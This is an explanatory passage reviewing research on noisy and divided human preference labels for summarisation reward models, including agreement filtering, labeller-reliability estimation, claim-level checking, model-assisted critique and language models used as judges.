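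A team collecting summary labels could run a similar check before dropping inconsistent labellers. If those labellers choose shorter summaries, or ones that copy less from the source, more often than the others do, removing them will change what the reward model learns as well as how noisy its data is.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Consistent labellers can still disagree with one another. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in two datasets of chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. They counted a pair as divided if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

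Three of the researchers then looked for causes in 50 pairs from each dataset that had divided the labellers. A pair could have more than one cause. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Other causes included formatting (20% and 32%), ambiguous requests (20% and 22%) and errors in the responses (14% and 24%). The researchers conclude that most disagreements came from personal preferences, not labelling mistakes.

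But they inferred these causes from the responses, without asking the labellers. If two responses differ in length, some labellers may pick the longer one because they want more detail, and others out of habit. Both reasons would count as disagreement over length, so the categories don't separate considered preferences from surface heuristics. Some causes, such as refusals of unsafe requests, are also unlikely to matter much for summaries.

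The team trained reward models with the pairwise loss that OpenAI used in 2020. Some were trained on a single combined label for each pair of responses, and others on every person's label. The table shows the average probability that a model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| | MultiPref, combined | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, combined | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
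| No one rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Labellers divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most labellers called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were almost as confident about pairs that divided the labellers as about pairs they agreed on. A combined label doesn't record the division, because a vote of four to three produces the same label as a vote of seven to nothing. Training on all the labels mostly made the models less confident about every kind of pair. It should have helped, because the loss for the wedding-dress summaries would then be lowest with a score gap of $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29. But new pairs come without votes, so a model has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree.

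A response that everyone finds average can also get the same single score as one that half of people love and half dislike. The team therefore trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It treats a difference between two rewards of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of more than 1.5 as a strong preference.

Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call the pair a tie and hardly anyone will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call the pair a tie, 23% will strongly prefer the first response, and 23% will strongly prefer the second. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

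The team tested how often each kind of model ranked a randomly chosen pair that labellers disagreed on as more divisive than one they agreed on. Guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary reward models were right 40% to 49% of the time, while the model with variances was right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual preferences about as well as the ordinary models. The improvement in detecting disagreement is modest, and training such a model requires several labels for at least some pairs. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison in 2020, so for most of its data nobody can tell which pairs would have divided a larger group.

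### Training only on pairs that labellers agree about

Developers could discard pairs of summaries that labellers disagree on. Gooding and Mansoor tested this on OpenAI's summary comparisons in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from pairs that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement similar to that of the original data, and one was a random sample.

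In one of their examples, 22 labellers split evenly between two similar summaries of a question about where to go on a road trip. In another, all 22 preferred a clear account of a relationship with a married man to one with a confusing sentence about what friends "see when they look at me".

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. The model trained on the set with a range of agreement predicted held-out labels best, and the one trained on the set with the lowest agreement did much worse than the others. They also used Kendall's tau to compare the models' scores for the SummEval summaries with the experts' scores.

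| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor report that training on pairs of summaries with a range of labeller agreement gave the best results for coherence and relevance, which are hard to measure automatically. They suggest that high agreement often reflects a large difference in quality, such as when one summary has bad grammar, and that a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial features.

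The table gives this only weak support. The model trained on a range of agreement did much worse on consistency, which is factual accuracy, than the one trained on the highest agreement. It also did much worse, by 0.34, than the model trained on the random sample, although the researchers say the two training sets had similar levels of agreement. Something other than agreement, perhaps the particular pairs or luck in training, must have caused that gap. The differences in coherence and relevance that the researchers attribute to agreement are smaller than that gap.

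They then used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. Training the reward model on pairs with a range of agreement produced the highest ROUGE scores before overfitting began, and training it on the pairs with the lowest agreement produced the worst. With the highest-agreement pairs, two of the three ROUGE scores didn't improve. But no one judged whether the new summaries were better. The firmest result is that pairs with very low agreement make poor training data on their own.

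The concern about superficial features is still reasonable. Suppose three of the invented labellers described earlier, who follow a surface cue on 70% of comparisons, judge each pair, and a developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts, which cover about 68% of pairs. Compared with using a single labeller, this raises the share of correct labels from 66% to 74%, but it also raises the share that match the cue from 87% to 99%.

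In most of the discarded pairs (68%), the cue favoured the worse summary and at least one careful reader chose the better one. Those pairs are the main evidence that the cue differs from quality. Filtering by agreement has made the labels more accurate, but it has also left almost nothing in the data to train the reward model on anything but the cue.

### Inferring which labellers are reliable

Developers can try to work out whose labels to trust instead of discarding pairs. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to do this without knowing any correct answers. Their method estimates a confusion matrix for each labeller, which is a table of how likely the labeller is to give each label for each possible true answer.

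The method usually starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates each labeller's error rates from those answers, then uses the error rates to re-estimate the answers. These two steps repeat until the results stop changing. In the second step, the probability that the true answer to item $i$ is $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

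where $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is the label that labeller $j$ gave, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that this labeller would give it if the true answer were $t$. Suppose one labeller who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 70% of the time pick B. If A and B are equally common, A's probability is $9/(9 + (7/3)^2)$, or 62%, even though B won the vote.

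Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to preference labels in a method called RGPO. For each pair of responses, RGPO infers whether the true preference is for one, the other or a tie, and drops the ties. It then trains the language model directly on the remaining pairs, without a separate reward model, and gives moderately more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. With five equally reliable labellers and the scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote has a weight of 0.51.

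On MultiPref, RGPO raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge. Results improved in most of the other tests. RGPO also classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every label had equal weight, so part of its effect comes from discarding disputed pairs.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. RGPO still improved many results on this dataset, which makes it less certain that the gains came from recognising reliable labellers.

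The formula multiplies the labellers' probabilities together, which assumes their errors are independent once the true answer is known. A shared heuristic breaks this assumption. Suppose two labellers always follow a cue that is right 60% of the time, and a third reads carefully and is right 80% of the time. The two cue-followers always agree, so they win every majority vote. The method then rates them as 100% accurate and the careful reader as 56% accurate. The next round changes nothing, so the process stops with the cue's answers as its estimate of the true preferences. Starting from different provisional answers wouldn't solve this, because the cue's answers fit the labels better than the true preferences do.

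An outside expert would quickly expose the mistake by checking only the comparisons on which the careful reader disagreed with the other two. The careful reader would be right on 73% of them.

Shared working conditions, as well as shared habits, could lead labellers to make the same errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful conditions could shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. Neither averaging nor checks based on agreement would then remove the bias. They have no data showing that this happens, but the deadlines in OpenAI's 2019 experiment did affect many labellers at once.

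### Noise to remove or information to keep

RGPO treats disagreement mainly as noise around one true preference. This is sensible when labellers misread a summary or choose at random, and developers have good reason to worry about such errors on close pairs. Wu trained reward models on chatbot comparisons after reversing some of the labels. The models learned almost nothing when the closest 30% of pairs were reversed, but still learned most of what they otherwise would have when the clearest 30% were reversed. Careless labellers would do less damage, since someone who guesses is still right half the time.

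Random labels may also make reward models rely more on surface features. When Wu reversed labels at random until they carried no information, the correlation between the reward models' scores and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were intact. The bias towards length in that case can't have come from the labellers' preferences.

*Diverging Preferences* treats much disagreement as information about what different people want. Disagreement can be informative even when everyone wants the same thing. For *Ruddit* (2021), labellers compared Reddit comments in groups of four to score how offensive each one was. When two comments were about equally offensive, labellers' disagreement helped to give them similar scores. The researchers therefore judged the labels by whether they produced consistent rankings, rather than by how often people agreed. They repeatedly split the labels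 for each group at random into two halves, ranked the comments from each half, and checked whether the rankings matched.

Likewise, if labellers split evenly over the two road-trip summaries, the split correctly indicates that neither is much better, and a reward model should score them about equally. Discarding the pair loses that information, and forcing a majority verdict creates a false difference between the summaries. This may be part of why OpenAI's reward model did better with low-confidence labels than without them.

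If labellers split because they weighed accuracy against coverage differently, the wedding-dress summaries need different treatment. Giving them equal scores would suggest that the choice doesn't matter, when some readers may care about it a great deal. OpenAI had defined a good summary by its own researchers' judgement, so it could have settled the question with a clearer instruction. A developer writing for many kinds of reader would have to decide whose preference to follow, or train a model to write summaries that are both accurate and complete, unlike these two.

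## Ways of helping labellers check a summary

Clearer instructions can specify how to weigh accuracy against coverage, but they don't help a labeller who hasn't noticed that a summary is inaccurate. Researchers have tried to make errors easier to notice by asking labellers for smaller judgements, asking them for evidence, or suggesting possible faults. They have also tried giving the whole job to a language model. Several of these methods made labellers agree more or report more faults, but fewer experiments checked whether the judgements were right.

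### One summary, claim by claim

Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example from SummEval that suits claim-by-claim checking. The source article reports that Manchester City want to sign Evangelos Patoulidis, a young footballer at the Belgian club Anderlecht, and have discussed compensation with Anderlecht's chairman. A model's four-sentence summary of the article makes five claims.

| Claim in the summary | What the article reports | Supported? |
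|---|---|---|
| He is one of the best players from Anderlecht's youth teams | He is one of the best talents from its youth set-up | Yes |
| Arsenal and Barcelona have noticed him | The same | Yes |
| He rejected a move to Barcelona's academy | He did so at 12, because his family wanted him to continue his studies | Yes |
| He is 14 | The same | Yes |
| He has attracted interest "from Barcelona to Barcelona" | Barcelona are interested | Yes, though the wording is garbled |

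The summary scores 100% for factual consistency because the article supports every claim in it. Its human ratings were 5 out of 5 for consistency and 3 for relevance. The summary never mentions Manchester City. To notice that omission, a labeller has to list the article's main points and look for each one in the summary.

Suppose the summary had wrongly said that the boy accepted the move to Barcelona. A labeller who was skimming would see the academy's name in both texts and might stop there, but one who had to answer yes or no about that claim would have to read the sentence. The score would then fall to 80%, the same as if the summary got his age wrong. Someone must still decide which errors matter most, and how to weigh them against a missing main point, before the answers can become a preference label.

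### Whether smaller judgements are more accurate

*LongEval* compares clause-by-clause checking with a single rating for the whole summary. It used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, most of them a little over 200 words long. Three people rated the factual consistency of each summary as a whole. Three others judged whether each clause was supported, and the score was the share of supported clauses.

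On the stories, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 points out of 100 for whole-summary ratings and 6.8 for clause-based scores. On the biomedical papers, the figures were 11.8 and 7.3, or 11.7 and 9.3 when the team stopped the models from copying long phrases.

Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because averaging many small judgements smooths out their errors. A summary of this length has roughly 20 clauses. If three people tossed a coin for each clause, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which looks better than 18.5. The real raters agreed more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa on single clauses of 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for papers.

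The two groups of raters also differed. The clause raters had each scored at least 85% on a test of spotting planted errors, while the whole-summary ratings of stories came from professional editors hired for an earlier project. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. Nobody measured which method was more accurate on the same summaries, so the comparison is evidence only of better agreement.

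Asking for smaller judgements was not enough to make crowd workers read carefully. The test of planted errors also asked about one clause at a time, yet the crowd workers who took it did far worse than the freelance writers. Their accuracy was 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and their agreement with one another (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.15, compared with 0.71 for the freelancers.

Clause-by-clause checking is also slow. The median time was 41 seconds per clause, so 20 clauses would take each labeller about 14 minutes and cost roughly $3.50 at $15 an hour. The team found that judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries similarly (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores), although the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. But if a summary contains a single false clause, a labeller who sees a random half will miss it half the time.

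By 2022, few researchers had adopted the practice of having people judge a summary in smaller units. The team surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, published since 2018. People rated whole summaries in 37 of them and judged smaller units in only six. Of the 44 papers with human evaluation of long summaries, 12 reported agreement between labellers.

### Facts taken from a reference summary

Labellers can also use smaller judgements to check whether a summary includes the important information. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split reference summaries into "atomic content units", each stating one fact. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test marked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary, and the summary's score was the share of facts they found. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.75, compared with 0.49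 among SummEval's crowd workers.

The workers agreed more partly because they had an easier question than the one preference labellers have to answer. They compared a summary with the reference, not with the article. A summary that includes every fact in the reference gets full marks even if it also invents one, and it gets no credit for including an important point that the reference lacks. This is a serious limitation for news, because OpenAI's audit found human-written highlights that left out the main point of the article.

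People can also disagree about where one fact ends and the next begins. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises content units because their size and content vary from one writer to another. Liu and colleagues accept that the choice of units is subjective but argue that it favours no system, because every system is judged on the same units.

A language model can write the units, but people may also misjudge their quality. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), raters found model-written units about as good as human-written ones. But the human-written units worked better for scoring summaries of shorter texts, so the raters had probably missed a difference that affects scoring.

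Liu and colleagues also had workers from the same pool rate whole summaries from 12 systems, for a sample of 100 articles. For some ratings, the workers gave only their preference, without seeing the article. For others, they saw the article and judged whether the summary covered its important information, or saw the reference summary and judged how closely the summary's content matched it.

| What the labeller could read | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation of systems' ratings with length |
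|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Summary and article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Summary and reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 |

Labellers agreed with each other most when they had nothing to check the summary against. The systems' average ratings with and without the article correlated at 0.93, so giving labellers the article barely changed which systems they preferred. In a smaller analysis of four labellers, a labeller's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other labellers' ratings with it.

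These labellers may have relied on a first impression and made little use of the article. Some overlap is reasonable, because a clear and detailed summary is appealing with or without its source, and averages over 12 systems hide differences between individual summaries. But labellers need to know what an article contains to judge whether a summary covers its important information. A developer could run the same check on preference labels by hiding the source from a second group of labellers. If both groups preferred the same summary in pairs where the source should matter, the labellers who had the source probably weren't using it.

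### Asking labellers to show their evidence

Requiring labellers to mark the text that supports a decision makes them at least look for it. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, required this of crowd workers who judged answers to search questions. They report that highlighting reduced spam and substantially improved the work without raising its cost of $0.40 per answer. They give no figures for the improvement, and the workers were not judging summaries.

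The team asked workers to highlight language errors in summaries, but found that the workers couldn't locate them reliably. Having workers correct the summaries was more successful. The team measured noise by dividing the variance between workers by the variance between summaries, so a lower ratio means less noise. The ratio was 1.00 for ratings of overall language quality and 0.36 for the amount of editing each summary needed.

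Editing raised the price per summary from about $0.15 to $0.40. The same $0.40 would have bought 2.7 ordinary ratings, and averaging those would have cut the ratio to about 0.38, so the edits gave little more reliability than spending the same money on extra ratings. The edits also show what each worker objected to, which a rating doesn't. But the workers were correcting language, so the experiment can't show whether editing helps people notice false statements.

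Another way to help labellers is to find the evidence for them. *LongEval* tested this by planting errors in 50 clauses, leaving 50 others unchanged, and having freelancers judge the clauses with and without relevant passages highlighted in the source.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median seconds per clause | Median for the first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
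| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Highlights saved time on the first few clauses, before labellers knew the text, but did not improve accuracy. Accuracy was 93%, which left little room for improvement, and the planted errors were simple, such as a changed name or an added "not". Almost all the labellers said in a questionnaire that they had to read the whole source anyway.

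They also found highlights less useful when a claim had no support. In an example printed by Haldar and Hockenmaier, an article describes sightings of a white humpback whale off Australia, while the summary claims that the whale "has been captured off the coast of Western Isles". Software can highlight the sightings, but there is no passage about a capture, so the labeller has to look through the rest of the article before rejecting the claim.

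Highlights worked best for text copied almost word for word. If labellers used them to compare two summaries, they would confirm a copied sentence more easily than a good paraphrase. Highlighting might therefore strengthen the shortcut OpenAI suspected in 2019.

### Faults suggested by a language model

After that experiment, OpenAI's researchers proposed asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labellers received a passage of up to 3,840 tokens and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and listed every fault they could find. Some worked alone, while others were given eight criticisms, written by a model trained for the task, that they could accept, edit or ignore.

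With this help, labellers found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. The share of model-written summaries in which they found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These results alone could mean that labellers had been missing real faults, or that the suggestions led them to complain about good summaries.

The team used deliberately misleading summaries to tell these explanations apart. Other labellers wrote summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw, recorded the flaw, and later checked whether anyone had found it. Labellers working alone found it 27% of the time, and those with suggestions found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But even with eight suggestions and no time limit, labellers missed more than half of the intended flaws.

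Assistance also led labellers to make more invalid complaints. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged a similar share of complaints to be valid with assistance (71%) and without it (73%), but assisted labellers made more complaints overall. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

The largest increase was in complaints about minor faults. In one printed sample, the model made five distinct criticisms of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights. All five concerned the spelling of "principals", and two proposed a wrong correction. Labellers marked those two as unhelpful, but a long list of small faults can still distract them from a serious one.

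The method depends on criticisms being easier to judge than summaries. Labellers agreed with each other around 75% of the time both when comparing criticisms and when comparing summaries, so their agreement rates are not evidence that criticisms were easier to judge.

The team had first tried helping labellers choose between two summaries, which is the task a preference label requires. They treated the majority choice of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written criticisms made labellers agree with that majority significantly more often, but the gains from model-written ones were small enough to be due to chance. This standard may have hidden some of the benefit. If most of the five people missed a flaw, an assisted labeller who noticed it and changed their choice would be marked wrong.

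The team also tried adding quotations from the passage or the summary to support each criticism. Labellers did not find more faults, but they saved almost a minute. Simply highlighting the wording that a criticism shared with the passage saved nearly as much time.

A model that learns to criticise from labellers may also learn to miss the flaws they miss, and this one had learned from the same pool of people it was helping. It also failed to explain some of the flaws it could detect. When the team gave it an honest and a misleading summary, its direct estimate of whether each had a flaw identified the honest one more reliably than its best criticisms did. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but labellers also found it harder to spot flaws in those models' summaries, so newer models would not necessarily make the labeller's job easier. Saunders and colleagues did not train a summarisation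 model on the assisted judgements, so the experiment can't show whether the help would have improved one.

### Using a model as the judge

Dai and colleagues point out that developers already use automatic scores to filter training data, choose among candidate summaries and reward a model during training. A language model can provide such scores without a labeller and is not affected by fatigue. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested how accurately three freely available models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, and how much those judgements varied when repeated. They used SummaC, a benchmark that combines six sets of human judgements, and had each model judge every summary three times with the same prompt.

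The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge accepts consistent summaries and how often it rejects inconsistent ones. A judge that guesses would score 50%.

| Judge | Alpha between its own runs | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
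| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. Switching off this randomness makes a model give the same verdict every time, but accuracy was slightly lower for all three models.

Asking the same model again is also a poor substitute for a second opinion. If Qwen3 were equally good at recognising consistent and inconsistent summaries, and its errors were independent between runs, a majority vote of three runs would be right about 89% of the time. It was right 80.6% of the time, because the model mostly repeats its errors. By contrast, pooling the judgements of OpenAI's 2020 labellers helped almost as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

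Self-consistency also depends on the task. On the SummEval summaries, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated their scores for coherence and consistency fairly well, but all three models had low alphas for fluency, perhaps because most of the summaries were fluent. When choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen3 made the same choice in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Qwen3, the newest of the three models, did best on SummaC, so today's leading models would probably do better on all these tests.

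Model judges have surface biases too. Dai and colleagues cite research in which models favoured their own outputs, or those of related models, and scored high-quality text, including human writing, too low. Training a model on scores from a judge in the same family might therefore reinforce the model's existing habits. Model judges are also prone to the spillover between qualities that Li and Chaturvedi measured.

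### Testing judges against doubtful labels

These accuracy figures treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 10% of them are wrong. A judge that matches 79% of the labels could then be right on anywhere from 69% of summaries, if it makes all the labellers' mistakes, to 89%, if it makes none. Its match rate alone isn't enough to tell where in this range it falls. A judge that shares the labellers' mistakes also scores higher than an equally accurate judge that makes different ones.

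A model used to judge summaries is likely to share labellers' biases if it was trained on human preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained this way may fit preferences that have little to do with the article. Their labellers rated GPT-3's summaries above those of three other models, whether they saw the article (3.76 out of 5) or not (3.72), although GPT-3's summaries contained the fewest facts from the reference summaries.

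An automatic score can also agree well with one set of human labels and poorly with another. When Liu and colleagues ranked 12 systems by ROUGE, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with people's ratings against the reference summaries, but −0.21 with their ratings against the articles. Language models used as judges had agreed well with SummEval's labels. But on individual news summaries, an early version of GPT-4 from 2023 had a tau of only 0.27 with the labels based on content units, while ROUGE reached 0.47.

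According to Dai and colleagues, most recent benchmarks for testing automatic scores rely on crowd workers. A developer might replace crowd workers with a model because the workers' labels seem unreliable, then approve the model because it agrees with crowd workers. That approval would be no more trustworthy than the labels the developer wanted to replace.

Combining a judge with a smaller number of human ratings reduces the cost but leaves this problem in place. Chaganty and colleagues estimate a system's average quality as

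$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \alpha g_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is a human rating of summary $i$ and $g_i$ is the automatic score. They rescale the automatic score to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a much larger set of summaries. The number $\alpha$ is the covariance between the two scores. If the people happen to rate a batch of unusually high-scoring summaries, the correction lowers the estimate. The number of human ratings needed falls by a factor of

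$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average human rating, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of noise between workers to real variation between summaries. For overall language quality $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfectly correlated judge would only halve the number of ratings. The automatic scores that the team tried saved just 7% to 13%.

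The team proves that this method gives an essentially unbiased estimate of what people would say on average. But if people overrate long or confident summaries, the estimate will have the same bias, however many people take part.

Researchers can plant errors in summaries on purpose, so that they know the right answer without asking a labeller. *LongEval* used planted errors to screen freelancers, and Saunders and colleagues used them to test assistance for labellers. The same summaries could test a model judge. However, planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes, so a judge that catches a swapped name could still miss that a summary is misleading as a whole when every sentence in it is accurate.
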